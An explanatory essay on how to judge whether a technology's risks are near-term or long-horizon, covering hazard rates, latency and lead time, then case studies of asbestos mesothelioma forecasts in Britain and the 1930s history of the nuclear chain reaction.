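# Judging whether a technology's risks are near-term or long-horizon

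## Hazard, exposure, dose and time: the ideas needed

A technological risk is the chance that something people have built, or could build, will do serious harm. Assessing one means estimating how bad the harm could be and when it might come. People usually describe the timing in loose words such as "imminent", "near-term", "long-term", "remote" or "speculative". Governments fund defences and courts order clean-ups partly because of these words, yet their meaning is often unclear. They mostly refer to a date, but it could be the date when a hazard first exists, when people are exposed to it, or when it harms them. A poison can exist for years before anyone touches it, and people can touch it for decades before they fall ill. The words also imply a probability, which the speaker seldom states.

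Dictionaries are of limited help in deciding how soon an "imminent" harm must be. The legal forum Just Security notes that in most contexts the word means impending, which does not have to mean "very soon". One edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* has "close rather than touching". If a boulder is balanced above a footpath, its fall is imminent in this sense throughout the years before it happens as well as on the day itself.

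Chemical regulators have an orderly way of taking such claims apart, and most of their vocabulary carries over to other technologies.

### Hazard, exposure, dose and risk

In 1983 the US National Research Council (NRC), which advises the American government on science, named four steps in any risk assessment: hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterisation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still follows these steps, as EPA's *The NRC Risk Assessment Paradigm* explains.

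A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it yet. For example, a sealed drum of solvent in a locked shed is a hazard. In hazard identification, assessors establish whether an agent can hurt people, and how. EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* ranks controlled studies on humans as the best evidence, but ethical concerns usually rule them out. Epidemiologists study real populations, usually without accurate data on how much of the agent each person was exposed to. Researchers can control the dose in animal experiments, but humans may respond differently from the animals.

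Exposure is contact between a hazard and the people or systems it can harm. The EPA defines it more narrowly, as contact with the visible exterior of a person, which suits chemicals but is too narrow for technologies that damage power grids or banks. Assessors measure or estimate how strong the contact is, how often it happens and how long it lasts. They also do this for agents that nobody has released yet, so estimating risk before anyone has been exposed is ordinary regulatory practice, though the uncertainties are larger.

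Dose is how much of a hazard reaches its target, counting strength, duration and number of contacts. The EPA distinguishes between the amount a person swallows or inhales, the amount the body absorbs, and the amount that reaches a particular organ. Some of the agent can be lost at each stage. Similarly, if someone sends a million fraudulent emails, filters catch most of them, people ignore most of the rest, and the harmful dose is the few that somebody believes.

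How harm varies with dose depends on whether there is a threshold. Where the biology points to one, doses below it do essentially nothing, and regulators look for a safe level. They take the highest dose that produced no observed ill effect and divide it by safety factors, typically 10 for the difference between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. If rats tolerated 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the reference dose for humans would be 0.1. Where there is no threshold, every dose carries some risk. EPA then draws a straight line from the lowest reliable data down to zero and calculates

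cancer risk = exposure × slope factor,

the slope factor being the steepness of that line. The line is partly an assumption: for carcinogens EPA uses it by default when it does not know enough about how the substance causes cancer, and the data often come from doses far above anything people normally meet.

A hazard without a threshold poses a risk from the first exposure. If there is a threshold and exposure grows slowly, the date to worry about is when exposure crosses it.

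Risk is the probability and severity of harm, given the hazard, the exposure and the dose. The National Research Council wanted agencies to clearly separate risk assessment from risk management, which is deciding what to do about the risk. The word "imminent" tends to mix the two, because it sounds like a forecast but people often use it to demand action on their problem before everyone else's.

### Four dates behind "near-term"

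Suppose chemists first make a new pesticide in 2030, farmers start spraying it in 2035, and the first cancers appear in 2055. Banning it and supplying a substitute would take three years, so anyone who wants to prevent all exposure has to start by 2032. In 2031, one person could correctly say the danger is 24 years away, counting to the first cancers, while another could correctly say it is one year away, counting to the deadline for acting. A third person could count to the first exposure, four years away, or to the capability, which already exists.

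The twenty years between spraying and cancer are the latency, the delay between exposure and visible harm. On EPA's scale, latency ranges from about a day or less for acute effects to seven years or more for chronic effects in humans. When latency is long, the absence of visible harm so far is poor evidence of safety. In 2045, after ten years of spraying, nobody has a tumour from the pesticide, but that would be true whether or not it causes cancer later.

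American judges have had to choose among these dates, because US waste law lets private citizens sue over an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western Inc* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the threat must be present now, although its impact may come later. A site that used to be dangerous does not qualify. Selya (2006), a federal appeals judge writing in a case against the company Mallinckrodt, explained the phrase "near-term threat" in a footnote. If someone releases a carcinogen today that may cause cancer in twenty years, the threat is near-term even though the harm is distant. These rulings interpret one statute and are not binding outside it, but the judges had a practical reason for dating the threat, since a court that waited for the harm would be too late to prevent it.

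The four dates do not always come in the same order as they did for the pesticide, or so far apart. With an explosion, exposure and harm arrive together, so latency is close to zero. If the first working version of a technology could escape from the laboratory that makes it, capability and exposure may also fall on the same day. In that case, the last useful moment to act comes before the technology exists, and waiting for a demonstration would be too late.

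### Three grades of possibility

Before asking when a capability will arrive, it helps to ask in what sense it is possible. A hazard can be allowed by physics, buildable with methods engineers already know, or available to actors who would use it.

Deliberately steering an asteroid into the Earth is physically possible, since asteroids already hit the Earth and a push at the right moment changes an orbit. Engineers have tested part of the method. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed that asteroid's path around a larger one. But hitting a chosen planet years later is much harder than nudging an asteroid, and the few organisations that could attempt it are space agencies that don't want to. It can therefore be reasonable to say both that this is possible and that it is not going to happen.

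A capability is reachable when real actors could achieve it with the knowledge, materials and money they have or could soon have. This is a much stricter condition than physical possibility, and it requires different evidence. A calculation or an example in nature can settle whether physics allows something. Showing that it can be built requires a prototype or a design with no unsolved steps. Whether the wrong people can get it depends on prices, supplies, skills and motives, on which a physicist may have no special insight.

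The grades also change at different speeds. The laws of nature stay fixed, methods can change suddenly because one discovery may solve the missing step, and access often widens more gradually as costs fall and instructions spread. Confusing the grades can lead people to conclude wrongly that a hazard is close because physics permits it, or that it is far away because nobody can build it today. The second conclusion holds only if the missing step is also known to take a long time.

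### Probability over time

Nobody knows when a capability or event will first occur, so a single date is too crude for most of these judgments. A careful forecaster can instead give an arrival distribution, the spread of probability over the years in which it might first occur. Engineers who study when machines fail already have the mathematics for this.

The central quantity is the hazard rate, the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. IEEE's *Hazard Function*, from the professional body for electrical engineers, defines it as

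h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)],

where F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t, and f(t) is the density of the arrival distribution at that time. The division is the important part. A newborn baby has only a small chance of dying at exactly 101, mostly because few people get that far. Someone who has just turned 101 has a large one.

To turn a hazard rate into a total probability, cut the period into very short slices of length dt. The chance of getting through one slice without the event is 1 − h(t)dt, which for a short enough slice is the same as exp(−h(t)dt). Getting through the whole period means getting through every slice, so the chances multiply and the exponents add. The chance of no event by time T is therefore exp(−∫h dt), and

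P(event by T) = 1 − exp(−∫h dt), with the integral running from 0 to T.

The integral is the area under the hazard curve. It can exceed 1, so it is not itself a probability.

At a constant rate of 1% a year, the area over a decade is 0.1, and the probability is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 10%. Over a century the area is 1 and the probability is about 63%. The yearly chances don't add up to 100% because a catastrophe that happens in year 12 cannot happen for the first time in year 80. The US standards institute NIST gives the median waiting time for a constant rate as 0.693 divided by the rate, which here is 69 years. A rate of 1% a year sounds negligible to someone planning next year's budget, but it means the event will more likely than not happen within a long human lifetime.

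In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses this compounding to argue that the natural risk of human extinction cannot be as high as 1% a century, because humanity has survived some 2,000 centuries. At 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. He puts the risk of natural catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in 10,000.

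That argument is strong because the record is so long and the dangers (asteroids, volcanoes) have stayed roughly the same throughout. A new technology has neither a long record nor stable dangers. Suppose the yearly risk of disaster from some invention is either 1% or 0.1%, and the two look equally likely at the start. Fifty years without a disaster would lower the probability of the 1% figure only from 50% to 39%, so they would be only weak evidence that the risk is the smaller one.

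In the second example, someone forecasts a 50% chance of a catastrophe within a century, and we want to know the chance of it happening in the next ten years. If the rate is constant, the answer is about 7%. But NIST also notes that only the exponential distribution has a constant rate, and there is no general reason for a technological hazard to follow that distribution. Even machines mostly do not follow it. TIBCO's *Weibull and Reliability/Failure Time Analysis* describes a "bathtub" curve for them, with many failures very early in life. All the hazard curves below give the same 50% over the century.

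| Hazard rate over the century | Chance in the first decade |
|---|---|
| Constant, 0.69% a year | 7% |
| 6.2% a year for ten years, then under 0.1% | 46% |
| Starts at 1.4% a year and falls steadily to zero | 12% |
| Starts at zero and rises steadily to 1.4% a year | 0.7% |
| Zero for 30 years, then 1% a year | 0% |

So two people can agree on the risk over the century and differ by a factor of more than sixty on the risk over the decade. Someone who expects nothing for 30 years and someone who expects the worst right away may seem to disagree but hold the same view of the total risk.

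The last row of the table describes a capability that is out of reach at first and then becomes a continuing danger. Hazard rates can also rise because more organisations gain access to a tool, even if the tool itself doesn't change. If five organisations hold a dangerous tool and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster with it, independently of the others, the combined hazard rate is 0.05% a year. If 5,000 such organisations hold the same tool, the chance of a disaster within a single year is 39%.

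### State risks and step risks

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction between state risks and step risks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. For example, without any means of deflecting asteroids, a strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029 because there is another year in which one could hit. A step risk occurs once, at a transition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The EA Forum entry gives advanced AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

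On the hazard curve, a state risk is a long plateau and a step risk is a spike. The total risk from a dangerous state grows with the time spent in it, so a society has reason to leave quickly. At 0.1% a year, the risk is 2% over 20 years and 18% over 200. Postponing a step with a 10% chance of disaster lowers the risk only if people use the delay to make the step safer or end up never taking it.

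Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model the hazard rate of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, and long-run survival is possible only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. If the rate stays above some fixed positive level forever, however low, catastrophe is eventually certain. Anyone who thinks the present rate is high and still hopes for a long future must therefore believe in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that humanity can get through. In this model, moving faster along the same technological path also reduces the total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level. In one calculation, where the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and rising, skipping ten years of the path raises the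 chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%.

For step risks they find no such simple rule. Developing twice as fast halves the time spent on each new technology, but it may also make each year more dangerous. If the yearly hazard exactly doubles, the total risk stays the same. The total rises if the hazard more than doubles and falls if it less than doubles. Stopping altogether is the safest course against pure step risks, but the worst against a state risk that is already present, because the danger then never ends.

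It is unclear how far this applies in practice. The case for speed assumes that all technologies accelerate together, including protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves show that if safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology speeds up, the chance of survival can fall to zero. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted the time of perils with little defence. They reply that societies will spend more on safety as they grow richer, so the hazard rate could rise for a while and then fall. The planner in their model need not care much about the distant future, but it does strike what it judges the best balance between consumption and safety, which governments may not manage.

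Many real hazards are also mixed. An invention may be risky to introduce and then stay dangerous for as long as people keep it, so the risk spikes and then levels off. A single figure for the risk per century doesn't show this pattern, which people need to know when deciding whether to hurry, wait or stop.

### Near on the calendar, or near relative to lead time

Lead time is the time needed to put an effective defence in place. Consider a coastal town that needs 20 years to plan, finance and build a sea wall, and expects dangerous water levels in 15. It is five years late already. Another town expects a storm in four days and can evacuate in one, so it has three days to spare. The storm is closer on the calendar, but the first town is the one that has run out of time. (Cryptographers make a similar comparison for codes that a future quantum computer might break.)

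If the harm has a latency, the latest date to start is the date of the first harm minus both the latency and the lead time. For the imaginary pesticide, this is 2055 − 20 − 3, or 2032.

American workplace law uses this comparison to define imminent danger. According to *Imminent Danger*, from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury immediately, or before normal enforcement procedures could remove it. The definition therefore depends partly on how quickly inspectors can act. For toxic substances, the agency adds that the harm itself need not be immediate.

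International lawyers have argued over the same point, because a state may use force in self-defence against an imminent attack. The classic standard comes from the American statesman Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", with no moment for deliberation. Brandis (2017), speaking as Australia's attorney-general in *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack in International Law*, called this too narrow for attacks that a terrorist can trigger remotely or a hacker can launch in a split second. Brandis proposed looking instead for the last feasible window of opportunity to act. In one example, a group is known to have planted bombs, and its members generally stop using their phones at some point before they try to set one off. Their phones have just gone quiet. Nobody knows whether the bombs will go off in an hour or a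 month, so under a strictly temporal test the government would have to wait.

The closing-window argument is open to abuse, because almost anyone who wants to act can make it. Brandis therefore adds a condition about likelihood: the attacker must be clearly committed to attacking, and the judgement must have a reasonable and objective basis in the available evidence. The condition is just as necessary outside the law of war. A closing window is a reason to act only against a hazard that is already probable enough, or bad enough, to justify a response, because the closing window does not make the hazard more probable.

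When the arrival date is uncertain, there is also no single day that is the last useful moment to start work. The hazard in the table that starts at zero and rises steadily has a 50% chance of striking within 100 years. If a defence takes 30 years to build and work starts now, there is a 6% chance that the hazard strikes before the defence is ready. If work starts in 20 years, the chance is 16%. Waiting therefore increases the risk even though the median date is a hundred years away.

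Starting early can also waste money, because a defence designed before anyone knows what the hazard will look like may turn out to be the wrong one. Sometimes it is cheaper to shorten the lead time by surveying the coast, drawing up the plans and settling who will pay, while leaving construction for later. If that work cuts the lead time from 30 years to 15, a town can wait two decades before building, with an 8% chance of being caught without a defence.

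## Asbestos: disease that follows exposure by decades

Like the imaginary pesticide, asbestos exposes people as soon as they use it but does most of its harm decades later. Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine fibres and do not burn. For much of the twentieth century, builders and shipyards used it for insulation and fireproofing. The main commercial kinds are chrysotile (white asbestos) and two amphiboles, amosite (brown) and crocidolite (blue).

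People who cut or disturb asbestos breathe in fibres that can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma, a tumour of the membrane around the lungs or abdominal organs. Mesothelioma is the most useful of these diseases for studying timing because it has almost no other cause. Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues (2005) note in *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain* that most patients die within a year of diagnosis, so death records are a good count of cases.

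### Seventy years from the first rules to the last ban

Doctors have known for over a century that airborne asbestos scars the lungs, as the campaign group ADAO (2024) points out. Britain's first asbestos regulations, introduced in 1931, covered the asbestos industry, but many of the people who later died were carpenters, plumbers and electricians who worked with its products. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a British asbestos factory had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked mesothelioma to the crocidolite mines there.

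British exposure was still rising at that point. *Projection of mesothelioma mortality in Britain using Bayesian methods* (Tan, Warren and colleagues, 2010) estimates that exposure peaked in 1963. In the United States, no federal agency recommended a workplace ban until 1976. American regulators cut the legal limit for workplace air in steps, from 12 fibres per millilitre in 1971 to 0.1 in the mid-1990s. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999.

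Latency explains part of the delay. Britain recorded 153 mesothelioma deaths in 1968, five years after the estimated peak in exposure, and about 2,500 a year in the 2010s. An official who counted these deaths in 1968 to judge the problem would have seen about 6% of the later yearly toll, and many of the people who would die had already inhaled the fibres. But latency is a poor excuse for the whole delay, because asbestosis and lung cancer were earlier warnings.

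### How the risk grows with dose and time

The standard model of mesothelioma comes from Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*. They studied 17,800 North American insulation workers, among whom 236 men had died of the disease by the age of 80 during twelve years of follow-up. The death rate depended on the time since a man first worked with asbestos, and his age at the start made little or no difference. Among men who started between 1922 and 1946, the yearly rate fitted

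death rate = b × t^3.2,

where t is the number of years since first exposure and b is a constant that depends on the fibres and the dose. For these men b was 4.37 × 10⁻⁸, which gives 2.3 deaths per 1,000 men per year after 30 years. Four other groups of workers, in factories and a mine, showed much the same pattern over time.

The exponent is uncertain, since any value between 2.5 and 4 fitted the data adequately beyond the first 15 years. In those first years the formula predicted too many deaths, and Peto and colleagues got a better fit by subtracting ten years from the time since first exposure and squaring the result. Part of that ten-year lag may be the time a tumour takes to grow large enough for doctors to find.

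EPA built its 1986 model on the lagged version. Each year's intake of fibres adds a risk that is zero for ten years and then grows with the square of the time. Adding up these contributions over all the years of exposure turns the square into a cube:

I(t) = K × f × [(t − 10)³ − (t − 10 − d)³]

- I(t) is the chance per year of developing mesothelioma, t years after first exposure.
- K is the potency of the fibres, which EPA set at 10⁻⁸ for mixed workplace exposures.
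- f is the concentration of fibres in the air, in fibres per millilitre.
- d is the duration of exposure, in years.

Each cube counts as zero while the number inside it is negative, so the risk is zero for the first ten years, and the second cube has no effect until ten years after exposure stops. While exposure continues, the risk rises with the third power of the lagged time. Long after exposure ends, it still rises, roughly with the square of that time.

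Suppose someone works for 20 years in air containing one fibre per millilitre. Twenty years after the first day, the first cube is 10³, or 1,000, and the second is zero, so the risk is 1 in 100,000 per year. Forty years after the first day, the cubes are 30³ and 10³, which differ by 26,000, so the risk is 26 in 100,000 per year, although the worker has inhaled no asbestos at work for 20 years. The simpler formula with no lag would give only a ninefold rise over the same period, so the 26-fold figure depends on the lag being about right.

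Here is the same calculation for 100,000 such workers, leaving out deaths from other causes.

| Years since first exposure | Mesotheliomas per year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 30 | 8 | 40 |
| 40 | 26 | 200 |
| 50 | 56 | 600 |
| 60 | 98 | 1,350 |

Less than 0.2% of the 60-year total appears in the first 20 years. In practice, the later rows would be somewhat lower because many workers would die of something else first. This is also why starting age strongly affects lifetime risk, even though it has little effect on the rate at a given time since first exposure. Peto and colleagues calculated that an insulation worker who started at 20 had about a 15% chance of dying of mesothelioma before 80. For someone who started at 50 under similar conditions, the chance was below 1%.

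A real study would usually follow a much smaller group. With 1,000 workers, the model predicts 0.025 cases in the first 20 years, so the chance of seeing none is about 98%. If the fibres were ten times as potent, the chance would still be 78%. A study that compared two such groups after 20 years would therefore probably find no cases in either, even though the model predicts about 14 cases in the first group and nearly 130 in the second over 60 years.

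For lung cancer, EPA (2008) measures dose as asbestos concentration multiplied by years of exposure, excluding the most recent ten years. The excess risk can rise sharply within about ten years of heavy exposure in middle age, and smoking roughly multiplies it. Lung cancer therefore gave an earlier signal than mesothelioma, but it was harder to attribute to asbestos because smoking also causes it.

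### The British forecast of 1995

Peto, Matthews and colleagues (1995), in *Continuing increase in mesothelioma mortality in Britain*, used the national death register to forecast mesothelioma deaths 25 years ahead. They divided men into five-year birth cohorts and found that death rates rose very similarly with age in each. Men born between 1943 and 1948 had the highest risk. The researchers assumed that younger cohorts would follow the same curve, scaled according to their deaths so far, and forecast a peak of 2,700 to 3,300 male deaths a year in about 2020.

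They also estimated that deaths would peak at only 1,300 a year, in about 2010, if much of the past increase had come from doctors getting better at recognising the disease and that improvement had stopped. They called this assumption extreme but arguable.

Male mesothelioma deaths peaked below the main forecast but well above the alternative. They averaged 2,140 a year from 2013 to 2017, according to *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2020*, an annual report by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The 2023 edition records 2,103 in 2020, the year of the predicted peak, so the main forecast for that year was about 30% to 60% too high. Male deaths had already passed the alternative's 1,300 by 2001.

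Two later forecasts came closer.

| Forecast | Predicted peak | Recorded average, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995, main | 2,700–3,300 men, about 2020 | 2,140 men |
| 1995, alternative | 1,300 men, about 2010 | 2,140 men |
| 2005 | 1,950–2,450 men and women, 2011–2015 | 2,560 men and women |
| 2010 | 1,929–2,156 men, 2016 | 2,140 men |

Hodgson and colleagues overcorrected in their 2005 revision, especially for women. They estimated female deaths from male deaths and predicted a peak of 276 a year, but the average from 2013 to 2017 was 420. In 2010, Tan and colleagues correctly forecast the height of the male peak, but they expected a rapid decline after 2016, and the decline was slow at first. HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* gives 2,146 deaths in 2024, the latest year available, including 1,771 among men. HSE expects total deaths to keep falling through the 2030s,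 though a clear decline among women may not come until the end of the 2020s.

In November 1995 a minister gave Parliament ranges for annual male deaths, based on the original paper: 1,300 to 2,100 in ten years' time, 1,300 to 3,000 in twenty, and 1,000 to 3,200 in thirty (Hansard, 1995). The actual numbers have stayed inside these ranges so far. The ranges are very wide, but they conveyed the uncertainty better than the single peak that people tend to remember.

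A forecast this long was possible mainly because the men had already inhaled the fibres, and exposure after 1980 had almost no effect on the timing or height of the peak. The forecasters were therefore working out the effects of past exposure, which is much easier than predicting what people will do. Nobody had measured the men's doses, but the deaths in each cohort gave an indirect measure of them. The disease also followed a similar course in very different groups of workers, and no treatment was likely to change the outcome much.

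The 1995 forecast was wrong because it assumed that death rates would rise with age in the same way in every cohort. In the 1990s, death rates in the younger cohorts began to rise more slowly with age than they had in older cohorts, probably because exposure fell sharply for everyone at once in the 1970s. A man born in 1920 could have worked with asbestos until he was 50, whereas for a man born in 1948 the heaviest exposure ended in his twenties or early thirties. Hodgson and colleagues therefore linked deaths to the rise and fall of exposure by calendar year and compared the exposure they inferred with records of asbestos imports. *The European mesothelioma epidemic* (Peto, Decarli and colleagues, 1999) applied the older method to several European countries, and within a few years death rates in France, Germany and Italy were lower than it had predicted.

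Forecasts can be much less accurate when they assume the wrong doses. In 1978 two American government institutes predicted 2 million premature cancer deaths from asbestos over 30 years, or about 67,000 a year. IERF (2026), in a submission to EPA that stresses how far American exposure has fallen, calls this prediction fallacious, and it has a good case that the number was far too high. Later researchers put the peak of American mesothelioma at about 2,000 cases a year. In 1995 British officials estimated that asbestos causes one or two lung cancers for each mesothelioma, which would bring the American total for both cancers to between 4,000 and 6,000 a year. The 1978 estimate had applied the risks of heavily exposed workers to millions of people who had inhaled far less.

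### Whether small doses carry proportionate risk

Nearly all the good data come from people who breathed a lot of asbestos at work. Most people alive today have inhaled much less, from old buildings and outdoor air. To estimate their risk, regulators usually extrapolate from the data on workers, assuming that risk is proportional to exposure and that no level of exposure is free of risk.

The EPA's 1988 assessment, listed in EPA (2023), gives an upper-bound lifetime cancer risk of 0.23 for each fibre per millilitre that a person breathes continuously. Someone who breathed 0.001 fibres per millilitre for life would therefore have a risk of up to 0.00023, or about 1 in 4,300. Britain's former Health Protection Agency (HPA) accepted the same kind of extrapolation when it assessed fires involving asbestos. It called the method reasonable and "unlikely to underestimate the risks", which leaves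 open whether it overestimates them.

There is some direct evidence of harm below the heaviest workplace doses. EPA (2008) cites studies that found more mesothelioma among people who lived with asbestos workers and among people exposed through their surroundings. HSE reports that only about a third of British women's mesotheliomas in the 2000s came from their own work or from living with a worker. The rest suggest that the background risk rose for people who lived through the years of peak use. Among Australian crocidolite miners, risk was roughly proportional to length of employment, even when the comparison included men who had stayed less than three months. This evidence is limited because even the lower exposures may have been substantial. Crocidolite mines were extremely dusty, and nobody knows how much asbestos a worker's wife inhaled from his overalls.

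Those who favour a threshold argue that many proposed mechanisms involve chronic inflammation, which a few fibres may be unable to sustain. They also cite the doses in worker studies. In a recent comparison of these studies, the groups with raised mesothelioma mortality had average doses above 16 fibre-years for crocidolite and 28 for chrysotile in textile mills. (A fibre-year is one fibre per millilitre for one year, so the worker in the example above received 20.) *Comparison of various methodological approaches to model asbestos thresholds for mesothelioma* (2025) puts the likelihood that a threshold exists at 60% for crocidolite and 84% for amosite. Some of its authors work for consultancies. Even if its figures are right, there is a 40% chance that crocidolite has no threshold, which is a large chance for a regulator to ignore.

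The worker studies cannot show whether there is a threshold dose below which asbestos causes no mesothelioma, because the expected numbers of cases at low doses are too small. Suppose 10,000 people breathe 0.01 fibres per millilitre for 20 years, a hundredth of the dose in the example. Asbestos will cause one or two mesotheliomas among them in 60 years if risk is proportional to dose, and none if the threshold is above their dose. No study could reliably detect that difference, particularly since a few mesotheliomas occur without any asbestos.

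The "amphibole hypothesis" holds that amphibole fibres are far more potent than chrysotile, and in its strongest form that pure chrysotile is practically harmless. The HPA puts the mesothelioma risk from equal exposures to chrysotile and the amphiboles amosite and crocidolite at roughly 1:100:500. But a critical review from 1996, which EPA cites against the hypothesis, found strong evidence that chrysotile causes both mesothelioma and lung cancer. According to the review, chrysotile may be a weaker cause of mesothelioma than amphiboles are, but there is no good evidence that it is a weaker cause of lung cancer. EPA's risk figure for chrysotile, which covers both diseases, is 0.16, only about 30% below its general figure for asbestos. The mesothelioma risk from a low dose of unidentified asbestos can therefore vary greatly depending on the mineral.

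How long the British mesothelioma epidemic lasts depends partly on whether there is a dose of asbestos below which it does not cause the disease. Gilham, Rake and colleagues (2018), in *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain*, used fibres in lung tissue to estimate the risk from present-day exposure. If exposure stays near its current level, they expect a lifetime mesothelioma risk of around 1 in 10,000, or almost 100 deaths a year after the effects of the old industrial exposure have faded. The number would be much smaller if there is such a threshold and most people's doses are below it.

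Lung samples give an early measure of asbestos dose. In Cancer Research UK's *Mesothelioma deaths to peak by 2015* (2005), Peto described the plan to collect them from young men having surgery for a collapsed lung. His team had assumed that exposure was negligible by then, but he said that this "won't be clear from the statistics for thirty years", or until about 2035.

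## The nuclear chain reaction: experts who thought it remote

The British mesothelioma forecasts could extend 25 years ahead because the men had already inhaled the fibres. Physicists in the 1930s had no comparable evidence for predicting when people would be able to release energy from atoms, and they did not know whether anyone ever could. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the idea moonshine. Nine years later a reactor was running in Chicago, and in August 1945 American bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one bomb each.

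The reactor and the bombs depend on a chain reaction. A neutron, a particle with no electric charge, strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom and splits it. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and usually two or three new neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If each fission causes more than one further fission on average, the reaction grows exponentially.

### Rutherford's moonshine

By 1933 scientists had been discussing atomic energy for thirty years, and the optimists had mostly been wrong. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes an American chemist who wondered in 1900 whether radium discs would soon light bicycle lamps. A few years later, newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. The energy was real, but radium releases it over many centuries, nobody could speed this up, and the decay of one atom did not set off the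 next. Ernest Rutherford, who had done much of the work on radioactivity, made a similar point in 1914 about a new H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956.

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but nearly all the protons missed, so the machine used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford discussed such experiments in a lecture on 11 September 1933, and accounts differ on how firmly he dismissed atomic power. Badash and colleagues quote him as saying that anyone who expects atomic power "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" is talking moonshine. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, leaves out the qualification. According to a 1939 biography, he added that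 people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

The qualified version was true. The last version is a forecast that does not follow from it, because some other way of splitting nuclei might waste less energy. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. Nuclei repel protons but not neutrons, and the *Nature* report of the lecture already describes the neutron as "a very powerful weapon of research".

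### Szilard gives up, and Fermi says ten percent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about the lecture in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) describes stopping at a red light on Southampton Row and realising, as he crossed, that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed and there was enough of it in one place. He is the only witness to this scene, and he recorded his account on tape decades later. But his patent application shows that he had the idea by the spring of 1934.

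Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test all 92 elements, but could not interest the physicists he approached. One of them, Patrick Blackett, told him he would have no luck "with such fantastic ideas in England". On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, asking to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and sent a telegram to get his patent back.

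Szilard then tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep the subject secret. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard is also the only source for this exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell it in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to their 2025 book about AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

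Fermi's 10% estimate may have been reasonable. Nobody had yet measured whether splitting uranium releases neutrons, and events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Fermi and Szilard disagreed more about how to act on the estimate. As Szilard remembered it, Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume it would happen and take precautions.

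Checking whether uranium fission released neutrons was also cheap and quick. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and his colleague Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's group and a French team found them too. Fission released about two neutrons for each one absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history.

According to Badash and colleagues, nuclear physicists in 1939 still thought that the next generation, if anyone, would build an atomic bomb.

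### Tonnes or grams: the Frisch–Peierls memorandum

The experts had a good reason for their view. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, a lighter form (isotope) that splits much more easily. In a block of natural uranium, the uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to keep going. Mixing the uranium with graphite, which slows the neutrons down, makes a chain reaction possible, and the Chicago reactor worked that way. But in a bomb that used slow neutrons, each step of the reaction would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, so the uranium would heat up, burst its container and spread out before much of it had split. The explosion would be about as strong as one from ordinary explosives. Estimates of how much natural uranium a chain reaction would need also ran to tonnes.

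Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, considered what would happen in pure uranium-235. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, but the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* notes that he had not put any numbers into it. Uranium's two main isotopes are chemically almost identical and very hard to separate, so few people had thought the case worth calculating.

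The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* argued that in pure uranium-235 almost every neutron collision would cause a fission, even if the neutron was fast. The number of neutrons would grow by a factor of 2.7 every four billionths of a second. At that rate, a chain reaction started by a single neutron could split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium in under a quarter of a millionth of a second, if the metal stayed together that long.

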